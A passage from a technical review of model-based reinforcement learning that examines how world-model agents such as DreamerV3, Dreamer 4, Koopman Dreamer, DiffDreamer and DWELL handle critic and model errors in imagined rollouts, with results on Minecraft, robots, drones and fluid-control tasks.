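With k = 0, this is the critic's direct estimate. If the model and the critic were both right, all the estimates would agree on average, so a large standard deviation among them can be a sign that the model or the critic is wrong.

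In the three-step example from the background section, the estimates are 6, 5.5, 5.86 and 6.27, with a standard deviation of about 0.28. If the model drifts at the third step into a strange state that the critic values at 15 instead of 5, the last estimate becomes 13.56 and the standard deviation rises to about 3.4.

Filos and colleagues measured this signal in the Muesli agent, on game levels it had trained on and on new ones, where the model and critic are less likely to agree. Averaging over 100 sampled action sequences instead of using one made little difference, so the signal takes little compute. A variant fixes the first action, which lets the agent consider the inconsistency when choosing an action.

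Unlike the value-consistency penalty, model-value inconsistency can be computed without a recorded real state for comparison. An agent can therefore measure it on action sequences that its new policy makes likely but that no recording covers. However, a critic that learns from imagined returns, like Dreamer's, is trained to match them, so the inconsistency can shrink during training even if the model is wrong.

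Liu, Peng and colleagues, in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, use disagreement to throw away suspicious rollouts before DreamerV3 trains on them. Alongside the model, they train five small networks to predict the encoding of the next observation from the present state and action. The disagreement is the variance of their predictions:

$$u(s,a)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\|f_k(s,a)-\bar f(s,a)\right\|^2$$

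where K is 5, $f_k$ is the prediction of network k and $\bar f$ is the average prediction. The filter then works in two stages:

1. It flags an imagined state if its disagreement is more than two standard deviations above the recent average for that step of the rollout.
2. It discards the whole rollout if at least a quarter of its states are flagged, which means four states in a 15-step rollout.

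Each step needs its own average because disagreement normally grows along a rollout. A version with one threshold for all steps did worse. The method also adds the disagreement to the reward so that the agent explores situations its model hasn't yet learned. The filter removes only the rollouts that stay unusually uncertain.

In a driving simulator, the average reward rose from 375 with plain DreamerV3 to 476 with the full method. Filtering alone beat DreamerV3 by a smaller margin. The full method drove further than DreamerV3, but its crashes were more severe, with an average intensity of 3,064 compared with 2,449. On six robot control tasks, the average rose from 457 to 608. Liu and colleagues chose these tasks because DreamerV3 does much worse on them from images than from exact state measurements, so the gain would probably be smaller on a random selection. They also don't compare the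 returns of discarded rollouts with real ones, so it's unclear how well the filter finds inaccurate rollouts.

Disagreement between networks can't reveal an error they all share. Networks trained on confounded data can all make the same wrong prediction, and an untrained value can be wrong even when the model is perfect. The MBPO failures are a practical example. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested two descendants of MBPO that filter, penalise or reject uncertain simulated data, and both failed until they received the same repair.

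Acting on the warning can also hurt performance. When Spieler and Behnke added a penalty for critic disagreement to an already trained TD-MPC2 planner, its average score on eight humanoid tasks fell from 761 to 166. Most of the drop came from a single reaching task, whose score fell from 5,037 to 399.

### Limiting drift over long rollouts

Another approach is to build a model whose errors grow more slowly. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Koopman Dreamer*, replace the recurrent update of DreamerV3's memory with one whose long-term behaviour they can control. It splits the memory into pairs of numbers, and at each step it rotates each pair by an angle θ and multiplies it by a factor ρ:

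$$\begin{pmatrix}u_{t+1}\\ v_{t+1}\end{pmatrix}=\rho\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta & -\sin\theta\\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}u_t\\ v_t\end{pmatrix}$$

The rotation suits repetitive movements such as walking. The model learns θ and ρ for each pair, but ρ must stay within set limits. At ρ = 0.95, 46% of a disturbance remains after 15 steps and 4% after 64. Other terms add the effects of the action and the random part of the state.

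Li and colleagues prove a bound on how far the simulated memory can drift. Write $\Delta_t$ for its distance from a reference trajectory, δ for the most that one step can add, and κ for the largest ρ plus an allowance for how the action's effect depends on the state. For κ other than 1,

$$\Delta_{t+H}\le\kappa^H\Delta_t+\delta\,\frac{1-\kappa^H}{1-\kappa}$$

If δ is 0.1 and the rollout starts with no error, the bound after 64 steps is about 1 for κ = 0.9, 6.4 for κ = 1 and 43 for κ = 1.05. The limits on ρ don't guarantee that κ is below 1, because κ also includes an allowance for the action.

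The model also has a training loss that Dreamer lacks. The model rolls forward along recorded actions without receiving the observations, and the loss compares its memory at every step with a memory corrected using the real observations. This is similar to the value-consistency penalty, but it matches states instead of values.

To measure drift, Li and colleagues gave each model 32 real steps and had it predict the next 64 from the recorded actions alone. Averaged over nine control tasks and all 64 steps, their model's squared error was 23% lower than DreamerV3's for observations and 21% lower for rewards. At the 64th step, however, its average reward error was slightly higher than DreamerV3's (1.26 compared with 1.19). It was still lower on eight of the nine tasks, so the remaining task must account for the higher average.

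The agent scored higher than DreamerV3's published results on eight of the nine tasks. In a simulated forest, it flew a drone to its target in 73.8% of 240 flights, compared with 53.8% for DreamerV3. Only one agent was trained for each method. Removing the limits on ρ left the success rate about the same but lowered the average return from 164 to 130 and made the drone's movements much less steady. Removing the term that lets an action's effect depend on the state cut the success rate to 8.8%, which means that much of the drone's success depends on something other than limited drift.

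Among six versions with different limits, the one with the smallest ρ, and so the strongest damping, had the lowest error in its memory, but versions with intermediate values predicted observations and rewards better. Strong damping makes the memory easier to predict, but it also removes information that a critic would need at the end of the rollout.

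## Use on robots, in Minecraft and with vision-language agents

Outside small benchmarks, agents that train on imagined rollouts have mined diamonds in Minecraft, learned to walk in an hour and steered clusters of tiny bubbles with ultrasound. These results show that the model, policy and critic work well enough together on each task, but not what each one contributes. The clearest separate test of the critic used a simulated water jet, which requires fewer resources than a robot or a large game.

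### Diamonds from the agent's own play

In Minecraft, a player starts with nothing in a randomly generated world. Getting a diamond means collecting wood, making progressively better pickaxes, and digging deep underground. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

Hafner and colleagues ran DreamerV3 on the Minecraft diamond task with its usual settings and no human examples. In each episode, the agent earned a reward of 1 the first time it obtained each of 12 items, from a log to a diamond. In all ten training runs, it found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, which is about 1,400 hours of play and took 8.9 days on one GPU. PPO and two other algorithms found none. At the end of training, however, DreamerV3 found a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes.

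A 15-step rollout covers three quarters of a second of play, so nearly everything the agent learns about the future has to come through the critic. With γ = 0.997, a reward 50 seconds away is discounted to 5% of its value, and a diamond 20 minutes away to practically nothing. The 12 rewards divide the route to the diamond into stages, so the critic only has to cover the time between one item and the next.

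The set-up was also easier than ordinary play in some ways. The agent could craft an item with a single action, received its inventory as a list of numbers, and didn't have to hold a key down for long to break a block. The replay loss described earlier trained its critic on real rewards, but Hafner and colleagues report no Minecraft run without that loss.

### What Dreamer 4 changed

Dreamer 4, from September 2025, learned to get diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game. Hafner and colleagues trained it on 2,541 hours of play recorded by paid contractors, including video, actions and a log of events such as crafting a tool. Many robotics problems are similar, because it can be unsafe to let a half-trained policy act. As with any fixed dataset, though, the agent can't correct an overestimated value by acting and seeing the result.

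Earlier versions of Dreamer used a recurrent model, which was fast but hard to scale to such varied data. Dreamer 4 uses a transformer, which computes each prediction from a stretch of earlier frames and actions rather than from one running memory. One part of the model compresses each frame into a set of numbers. The other predicts the numbers for the next frame by starting from random noise and cleaning it up in four passes, where similar models typically need 64 or more. The model has 2 billion parameters but still generates 21 frames per second on a single GPU, about the speed of the game.

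The simulation state is now a window of up to 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds. These frames are all real when a rollout starts, and generated frames gradually replace them. Hafner and colleagues add a little noise to the past frames so that small flaws in the generated ones do less harm.

Training has three phases:

1. The model learns to predict the recorded video.
2. The same network also learns to predict the recorded actions and rewards for 20 tasks, such as mining iron ore. The result is a policy that imitates the players.
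3. The agent imagines rollouts from recorded situations and improves its policy on them. Only the policy and the value function change in this phase.

Two precautions keep the model from predicting success too often. The model can't use information about the agent's task, so it can't learn that players trying to mine iron tend to find it. It also learns its dynamics only from a uniform sample of the recordings, not from the extra clips that Hafner and colleagues selected because the player succeeded.

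Some confounding could remain because the window is short. If a player saw a diamond half a minute ago and now turns back towards it, the model no longer has the frame that explains the turn. It could learn that turning makes diamonds appear, as the model in the T-maze did with food. Hafner and colleagues don't test for this.

### A policy objective that ignores size

Dreamer 4 also replaced the policy loss. As before, the program computes an advantage for each imagined step, the lambda-return minus the value. Its new objective, PMPO, uses only the sign of the advantage. Write $D^+$ for the imagined states where the advantage is zero or positive, $D^-$ for the others and N for the total number. The loss is

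$$L_{\text{policy}}=\frac{1-\alpha}{|D^-|}\sum_{i\in D^-}\ln\pi(a_i\mid h_i)-\frac{\alpha}{|D^+|}\sum_{i\in D^+}\ln\pi(a_i\mid h_i)+\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi(\cdot\mid h_i)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{prior}}(\cdot\mid h_i)\right]$$

with α = 0.5 and β = 0.3. The first two terms make bad actions less likely and good ones more likely. The third holds the policy close to $\pi_{\text{prior}}$, a frozen copy of the policy that imitates the players.

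Hafner and colleagues chose PMPO because it gives every task equal weight without rescaling returns. It also changes how errors in the bootstrap value affect the update. Suppose two actions have advantages of 5 and 0.1. REINFORCE gives the first 50 times as much weight, while PMPO weights them equally, so a single badly overestimated final state can't dominate an update. But if an action's true advantage is -0.1 and the critic's error adds 0.2, the sign flips, and this small error affects the update as much as a large one would.

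The value function is trained only in the third phase, when it learns to predict imagined lambda-returns. Hafner and colleagues don't describe also training it on recorded rewards, as DreamerV3 does. The value at the rollout's end is therefore tied to real experience only indirectly, through the recorded frames where rollouts start and a reward predictor trained on recorded rewards. If that predictor overestimates rewards in some situations, the error can feed back through the value function, and no new data will correct it. The pull towards the players' behaviour probably matters a great deal, because it keeps rollouts close to situations that the recordings cover.

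### Dreamer 4's results

Hafner and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes. They compared Dreamer 4 with VPT, an OpenAI agent that imitates 270,000 hours of web video, and with Gemma 3, a vision-language model that they trained to imitate the same recordings Dreamer 4 used. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each agent obtained an item:

| Item | VPT | Gemma 3 | Dreamer 4, imitation only | Dreamer 4, after imagined rollouts |
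|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 84.3 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ingot | 0.1 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

The last two columns show the same agent before and after the third phase, so their difference measures what training on imagined rollouts added. The gain was small for easy items and large for hard ones. The agent also got faster, reaching the iron pickaxe in 13.3 minutes on average instead of 17.0.

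Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds in seven of 1,000 episodes. Its task differs too much from DreamerV3's to compare this rate with DreamerV3's 0.4%. Dreamer 4 had twice as long per episode, but it had to work from the screen image alone and craft items with the mouse.

During the test, a fixed script also helped Dreamer 4 with the long horizon by giving it one task at a time: mine ten logs, make 20 planks, build a crafting table, and so on. Each task had its own reward, so the value function never had to estimate how mining a log contributes to eventually getting a diamond.

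A person playing inside the model could complete 14 of 16 tasks, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model tested. The model's weak point was the inventory, where items were sometimes unclear or changed over time. These errors could affect the bootstrap value, since a player with three iron ingots is much closer to making a pickaxe than one with none.

None of these comparisons isolates the value function. The third phase adds imagined rollouts, a value function and a new policy objective together, and the other ablations change the model and measure its video quality. Running the third phase with only the rewards inside each rollout would show how much the value function contributes. Fitting the value function to recorded rewards as well as imagined ones would test whether tying it to real experience helps.

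### Learning on physical robots

Hafner and colleagues also trained the Dreamer 4 model on videos of a robot arm, and people could steer the simulated arm to pick up objects. The team didn't train a policy for a real arm, but earlier versions of Dreamer had already run on real robots. *DayDreamer* (2022) describes a four-legged robot that learned in the real world, without a simulator or prior skills. After one hour it could roll off its back, stand up and walk.

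In the versions of Dreamer that this work builds on, the critic learns only from imagined returns that start at real states, so real practice corrects it only indirectly, through the world model. If the critic overrates a leg movement, the robot soon tries it and falls, and the model learns from the fall. Learning to walk in an hour is a striking result for the whole agent, but it doesn't show that the critic is accurate, because a robot could learn to walk with a rather inaccurate critic that ranked movements roughly correctly.

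In *Model-based reinforcement learning for ultrasound-driven autonomous microrobots*, Medany, Piglia and colleagues (2025) used DreamerV3 to control microrobots in an artificial blood vessel. Each robot is a cluster of gas bubbles, 2 to 5 thousandths of a millimetre wide. Eight ultrasound transducers around the vessel push the cluster, and the agent chooses which one to switch on and at what frequency. Bubbles of different sizes respond differently, which makes the robots hard for a person to steer.

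Six hours of training on the real equipment produced no improvement. Medany and colleagues blamed the reward function and built a simple simulation of the task to test other reward functions. The simulation has walls, targets and a moving dot, but leaves out most of the physics of the bubbles. On a simulated racetrack, DreamerV3 learned the task in 600,000 steps, compared with about 25 million for PPO.

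After practice in this simulator, the agent adapted to the real equipment in about two hours, whereas training could otherwise take up to ten days. It reached 90% of its targets in various real channels within an hour of further training. In a channel it had never encountered, it succeeded half the time at first and more than 90% of the time after another 30 minutes.

In the first failure, the algorithm made no progress, but it reached 90% success after changes to its reward and preparation. Those changes could easily hide the effect of a better or worse critic. In the simulator, Medany and colleagues varied the reward function, the number of skipped frames and the amount of training per step. None of these experiments tests how the agent values the end of a rollout.

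### A drone among moving gates

*DiffDreamer* (Li, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) uses a learned model only for the part of a drone's environment that engineers can't already calculate. The drone has to fly through a series of moving gates. A physics simulator computes the drone's motion, and a Dreamer-type recurrent model predicts the gates. In each rollout, the same action updates the state of both the simulator and the model.

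The reward also has two parts. The physics simulator has derivatives, so the agent can improve smooth rewards, such as flying towards the gate, by backpropagating through the drone's motion. Passing a gate is an all-or-nothing event without a useful derivative, so a critic estimates the later rewards for that. Write $r^{\text{smooth}}$ for the smooth rewards, V for the critic's estimate, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ for two weights. The policy's loss is

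$$L_{\text{policy}}=-w_1\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\,V(h_t,x_t)-w_2\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\,r^{\text{smooth}}_t$$

where $x_t$ is the drone's position, speed and orientation. The second sum simply stops at the horizon. For smooth rewards this agent has no bootstrap value at all, so it is as shortsighted as the first Dreamer without its critic. That may be acceptable for a reward like flying towards the gate, which tells the agent at every moment whether it is doing well.

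In simulation, Li and colleagues counted how many gates each agent passed in 512 steps:

| Agent | Gates at up to 1 m/s | At up to 1.5 m/s | At up to 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| PPO | 14 | 8 | 3 |
| Physics simulator without a learned model | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| *DiffDreamer* | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| *DiffDreamer* without the reward for passing gates | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| *DiffDreamer* without the smooth rewards | 7 | 4 | 2 |

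Li and colleagues don't give training times in hours. Their policies also flew a real drone through moving gates, but they present these flights only as a proof of concept. A motion-capture system supplied the positions of the drone and the gates, so the drone didn't use its own cameras.

The critic learns from imagined returns, so recorded experience affects it through the model. Removing the reward for passing gates leaves the critic with nothing to estimate, but it also removes the reason to fly through a gate rather than just towards it, so that row doesn't isolate the critic's effect. Isolating it would require training an agent with the reward but without the value beyond the horizon.

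### A water jet, with and without a critic

In November 2026, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues ran that experiment in *Learning Control-Oriented World Models for Fluid–Solid Interaction*, entirely in simulation. In three of the four tasks, a movable nozzle keeps one or two balls in the air with a jet of water. In the fourth, a 12-segment eel swims along a path.

Simulating the water takes tens of thousands of particles or grid cells. The learned model predicts only the balls, the nozzle and a short summary of the flow. For the eel, it predicts the body and the flow beside it. The agent backpropagates through rollouts of 16 steps (32 for the eel) and adds the critic's value at the end. It computes rewards with known formulas instead of a learned predictor, but errors in predicting the balls still make the rewards wrong.

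In the Transport task, the jet has to carry a ball to a series of places, with 250 steps for each. Without a critic, the agent failed at every horizon Zhang and colleagues tried. All were shorter than 250 steps, so most rollouts ended before it was clear whether the ball would arrive in time. With a critic, 16 steps gave the best return for the computing time.

Like the experiments on the first Dreamer, this shows that the agent needs some value at the end of a rollout, but not how accurate that value must be. The critic learns only from imagined returns on rollouts that start at stored states, and Zhang and colleagues did not test any other way to train it.

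They checked whether the model ranks actions correctly, which most studies don't do. From each of 32 states, they took the policy's action sequence and 15 slightly altered versions, and ran all 16 in both the learned model and the full simulator. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.90 for balancing two balls, 0.80 for Transport, 0.79 for moving two balls in a circle and 0.69 for the eel. So the model usually, but not always, ranks the better of two similar plans higher. The same formula scored both sets, so this test would not reveal an error in the formula.

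In another experiment, the partial model needed information about the water for the agent to learn the balancing task. Zhang and colleagues gave this information to only some of the networks. The agent failed when the policy and the critic had it but the model didn't, and learned when only the model had it. Without it, the model predicts the average effect of the water, so the policy learns actions that suit an average jet rather than the real one.

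Training on the three jet tasks took 1.4 to 1.8 GPU-hours for 2 million simulator steps, compared with 5.1 to 6.6 for the best earlier method. Training the eel took 8.8 hours, slightly longer than with the earlier method. However, the eel completed all 25 test paths for much of its later training, while the earlier method never completed more than 52%. Most of these results come from single training runs. On Transport, three runs gave an average return of 11.5, compared with 7.4.

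### Fitting the critic first in a vision-language agent

A vision-language model has broad knowledge from images and text, but its critic must be trained from scratch. *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds*, from October 2026, addresses this with an agent called DWELL. DWELL freezes a model with 3 billion parameters and adds two small sets of trainable weights, one that turns the model into a latent world model and another that turns it into a policy.

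On three of its five tasks, DWELL's rollouts are only four steps long. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, if the critic overrates every state by 1, the first target is 0.96 too high. Early imagined updates therefore depend almost entirely on the critic. Before any imagined updates, DWELL warms up the critic by fitting it to n-step returns from recorded experience, which takes 20 to 100 updates on the two simplest tasks. The warm-up helps only if real and imagined rewards are on the same scale. In one task, reaching the goal earns 10 in the environment but 0.1 in imagination, so a critic trained on unscaled real returns could start with values 100 times too high.

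These returns also reflect the policy that collected the data. In the two simplest tasks, that policy acted at random, so the critic starts by estimating the value of acting at random.

All five tasks are in simulation. The table gives success rates for four of them, averaged over three training runs. PPO and GRPO train the same vision-language model without a world model, and LeWorldModel is another latent world model that the researchers adapted to the same agent:

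| Task | Before training | PPO | GRPO | LeWorldModel | DWELL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 13% | 29% | 21% | 44% | 53% |
| FrozenLake, crossing ice with holes | 14% | 22% | 19% | 29% | 51% |
| Finding objects in a room | 23% | 28% | 73% | 29% | 39% |
| Household chores | 1% | 6% | 10% | 13% | 18% |

DWELL did best where an action has consequences that the present image doesn't show, such as pushing a box into a corner. In the room, the image often shows enough, and GRPO did far better. DWELL's lead over LeWorldModel on household chores is small, about three successes over all three runs, and each test had only 20 episodes. The published figures for the fifth task, moving objects with a robot arm, conflict. The paper's table lists DWELL's average as 28%, but its scores on the four parts average 21%. The text puts GRPO slightly ahead, but the table lists it at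 17%.

The researchers removed several parts of DWELL one at a time. Removing the loss that trains the model's predictions hurt performance most, and an agent with a frozen model stopped improving early. They did not remove the warm-up, and the comparison with LeWorldModel doesn't show the warm-up's effect either, because that agent's critic got the same one.

DWELL also uses real experience after the start of training. In Sokoban and FrozenLake, it tests each updated policy on held-out real transitions, and if the policy no longer ranks the actions there well enough, it undoes the update to both the policy and the critic. This check could prevent some of the harm from a bad bootstrap value, whatever its cause, but the ablations don't cover it. On the household chores, the agent collects no new experience during imagined training, so its critic learns from real rewards only during the warm-up.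 Leaving out the warm-up there would be the most informative test.
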